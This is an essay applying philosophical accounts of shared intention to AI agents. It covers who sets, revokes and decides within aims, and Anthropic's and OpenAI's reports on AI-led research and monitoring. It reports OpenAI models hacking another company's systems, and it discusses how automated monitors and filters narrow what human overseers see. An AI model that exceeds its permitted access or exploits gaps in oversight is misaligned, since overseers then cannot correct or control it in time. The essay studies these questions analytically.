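Suppose Ana and Ben sustain the committee's scoring rule, and the agent supplies the scores, out of ten, for price, speed and quality. Zoe gets 7, 7 and 8, which total 22. Xavier gets 8, 6 and 7, which total 21. If the agent gives Zoe 6 for quality instead of 8, her total drops to 20 and the company intends to buy from Xavier instead. The two-point difference in one score changes what the company intends, even though everyone has followed the rule and Ana and Ben can still change it whenever they like.

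Ana and Ben therefore have the power to revise or abolish the procedure, while the agent has much of the power over the decisions made under it. The agent can have this power without being a participant, since a person who supplied the scores only for her wages would have the same influence. Ana and Ben can reduce the agent's influence by checking the scores, or by using a rule under which small differences in one score rarely change the decision.

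If the agent did share the intention to choose a supplier, Ana would have to take account of its intention as well as Ben's. She would intend all their plans to mesh, and would have a reason to bargain with the agent instead of overriding it. This might seem to guarantee the agent some power. Roth similarly argues in *Practical Intersubjectivity and Normative Guidance* that shared intention serves to share power among the participants as well as to coordinate them.

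If Roth is right, someone who makes every decision alone but calls the project joint is missing part of what shared intention is for. Ana would then have to give the agent some say if she wanted to share an intention with it. But shared intention can fail to serve its function, just as a heart can pump badly, and Roth's suggestion doesn't specify how much power each participant should get. The participants in Bratman's examples may look like equals partly because he set aside cases where one has authority over another. Shapiro's captain and her crew share an intention despite having very unequal power.

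On Bratman's account, a participant can also end a shared intention by dropping out, because the participants' intentions depend on one another. If the agent dropped out, the three of them would no longer share an intention, but Ana and Ben could form a new one between themselves the same afternoon. The agent's departure would matter much more if only it could read the suppliers' price files, but that bargaining power would come from its abilities, and it would have the same power even if it shared no intention with them.

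### A veto on stopping

On Gilbert's account, if the agent were a party to the joint commitment, it could block Ana and Ben from cancelling the search for a supplier, unless they had all agreed otherwise beforehand. Access to files alone wouldn't give the agent this power.

The power to block the cancellation of a joint commitment differs from voting power. On a committee that decides by majority, two extra copies took the agent from one vote among equals to complete control. Extra copies would not add to its power to block a cancellation, because any single party can already do that. They would only give Ana and Ben more parties to ask. A party can rarely bring about a cancellation, however, because everyone else must agree.

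A veto of this kind affects what people owe each other, not what they can physically do. Ana and Ben would break a commitment if they switched the agent off in the middle of the search, but the agent couldn't make them continue. Its veto would give it practical power only if Ana and Ben cared about keeping their commitments, or if someone else enforced them.

If the agent isn't a party, it can't block cancellation in this sense. Ana and Ben may still be jointly committed to accept its choices, in which case neither can end the arrangement alone. Ben might therefore be the one preventing Ana from changing the system, even when both are unhappy with what the agent is doing.

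The table applies the four questions to each account.

| Account | Who sets the aim? | Who can revoke it? | Who decides within it? | Who can be held to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searle, AI not a participant | Humans with we-intentions | People who together withdraw recognition | Whoever has the status, though the agent's messages can settle the matter | Humans |
| Searle, AI a participant | Humans and AI agents | Humans and AI agents, since both give recognition | The same, but the agent may now exercise power of its own | Humans, and any agent that recognizes its duties |
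| Bratman, AI not a participant | People who sustain the procedures | The same people | Whoever supplies the inputs, including the agent | Humans, mainly through the norms of planning |
| Bratman, AI a participant | Humans and AI agents, by bargaining | Any participant can end this shared intention, but the others can form a new one | The participants, perhaps unequally | All participants, through the norms of planning |
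| Gilbert, AI not a participant | The people who are jointly committed | Those people together | Whoever they have agreed to accept, including the agent | Those people, who answer to one another |
| Gilbert, AI a participant | All the parties | All the parties together, unless they agreed otherwise | Whoever they have agreed to accept | All the parties, including the agent |

The answers in the fourth column change least. The agent can decide a great deal within an aim if people let it score the suppliers or draw up the shortlist, whether or not it is a participant. Participation matters more for who can revoke the aim and who can be held to it. An organization could therefore establish that its AI systems have no collective intentions and still not know who makes most of its decisions.

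### Research at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company used a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a high-level prompt and supervises, and AI can do most of the task. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

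These figures mainly concern who decides how to pursue a given aim. Someone gives Claude a high-level prompt and Claude settles most of the steps, just as someone might tell the purchasing agent to find a supplier and leave the rest to it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5 would also identify the problem and deploy the solution without human involvement, which would bring it much closer to setting aims. The 26% measures share of work, not power. A quarter of the tasks could include the ones everything else depends on, or could be largely routine work that any competent assistant would do the same way.

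OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still choose what the company researches and which ideas and findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents rarely do high-level planning, but that they put in the equivalent of 3.1 workdays for every eight hours people work in OpenAI's research organization.

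If OpenAI's statement is accurate, people set the aims there and can revoke them. They have used the power to revoke. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The pause is good evidence that people at OpenAI can stop at least some of the work. But they stopped it after the models had acted, and the power to revoke is less useful when people learn too late that they need to use it.

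People can also judge which ideas to pursue while agents decide which ideas those people see. A researcher who picks the best of three proposals is in Ana's position if an agent has already discarded seventeen others. OpenAI's statement doesn't rule this out, though its report that agents rarely do high-level planning suggests that this isn't yet common for the largest decisions. It may be more common for small ones, such as which failed experiment to revisit.

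Tom's Hardware reports that in an Anthropic study of such decisions, models chose a better next step than the human researcher 64% of the time. However, Anthropic deliberately picked the 129 moments in the study because the human's choice could have been improved, so the result doesn't show that models generally have better judgement than researchers. It also doesn't show who makes the decisions, although researchers who believed that the models were usually right might start to accept their suggestions without much thought.

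Anthropic also uses software to select which of its agents' transcripts people review. About 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August, and an automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. The monitor made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 20,000 in total. A second system checks what the agents have already done. Mint reports that it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human, or about one flagged transcript in 2,000.

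Nobody could read all 100,000 transcripts, and a good filter leaves people with more power than a random sample would. The people at Anthropic can presumably change the filter or read other transcripts, but their power to intervene depends on what the filter passes on, just as Ana's power to choose a supplier depends on the shortlist. On Bratman's account, the people sustain the procedure and the software supplies many of its inputs. On Searle's, people could also stop recognizing the agents' authority to do research, but they would have no reason to until they knew what the agents were doing. Nothing in either company's figures suggests that it would need its models' consent to cancel a project, so the veto that Gilbert's account would give an AI party plays no part here.

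Both companies reported on themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. The way Anthropic produced its index makes outside checks more important. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company compiled a sample of about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out those tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the automation levels.

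The ratings may still be right, but a bias shared by the models could affect both the investigation and the grading, much as the three agents on Ana and Ben's committee always voted alike. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could check the ratings against tasks they had sampled themselves. They could also read some transcripts the filter didn't pass on, and ask researchers which proposals they had never seen.
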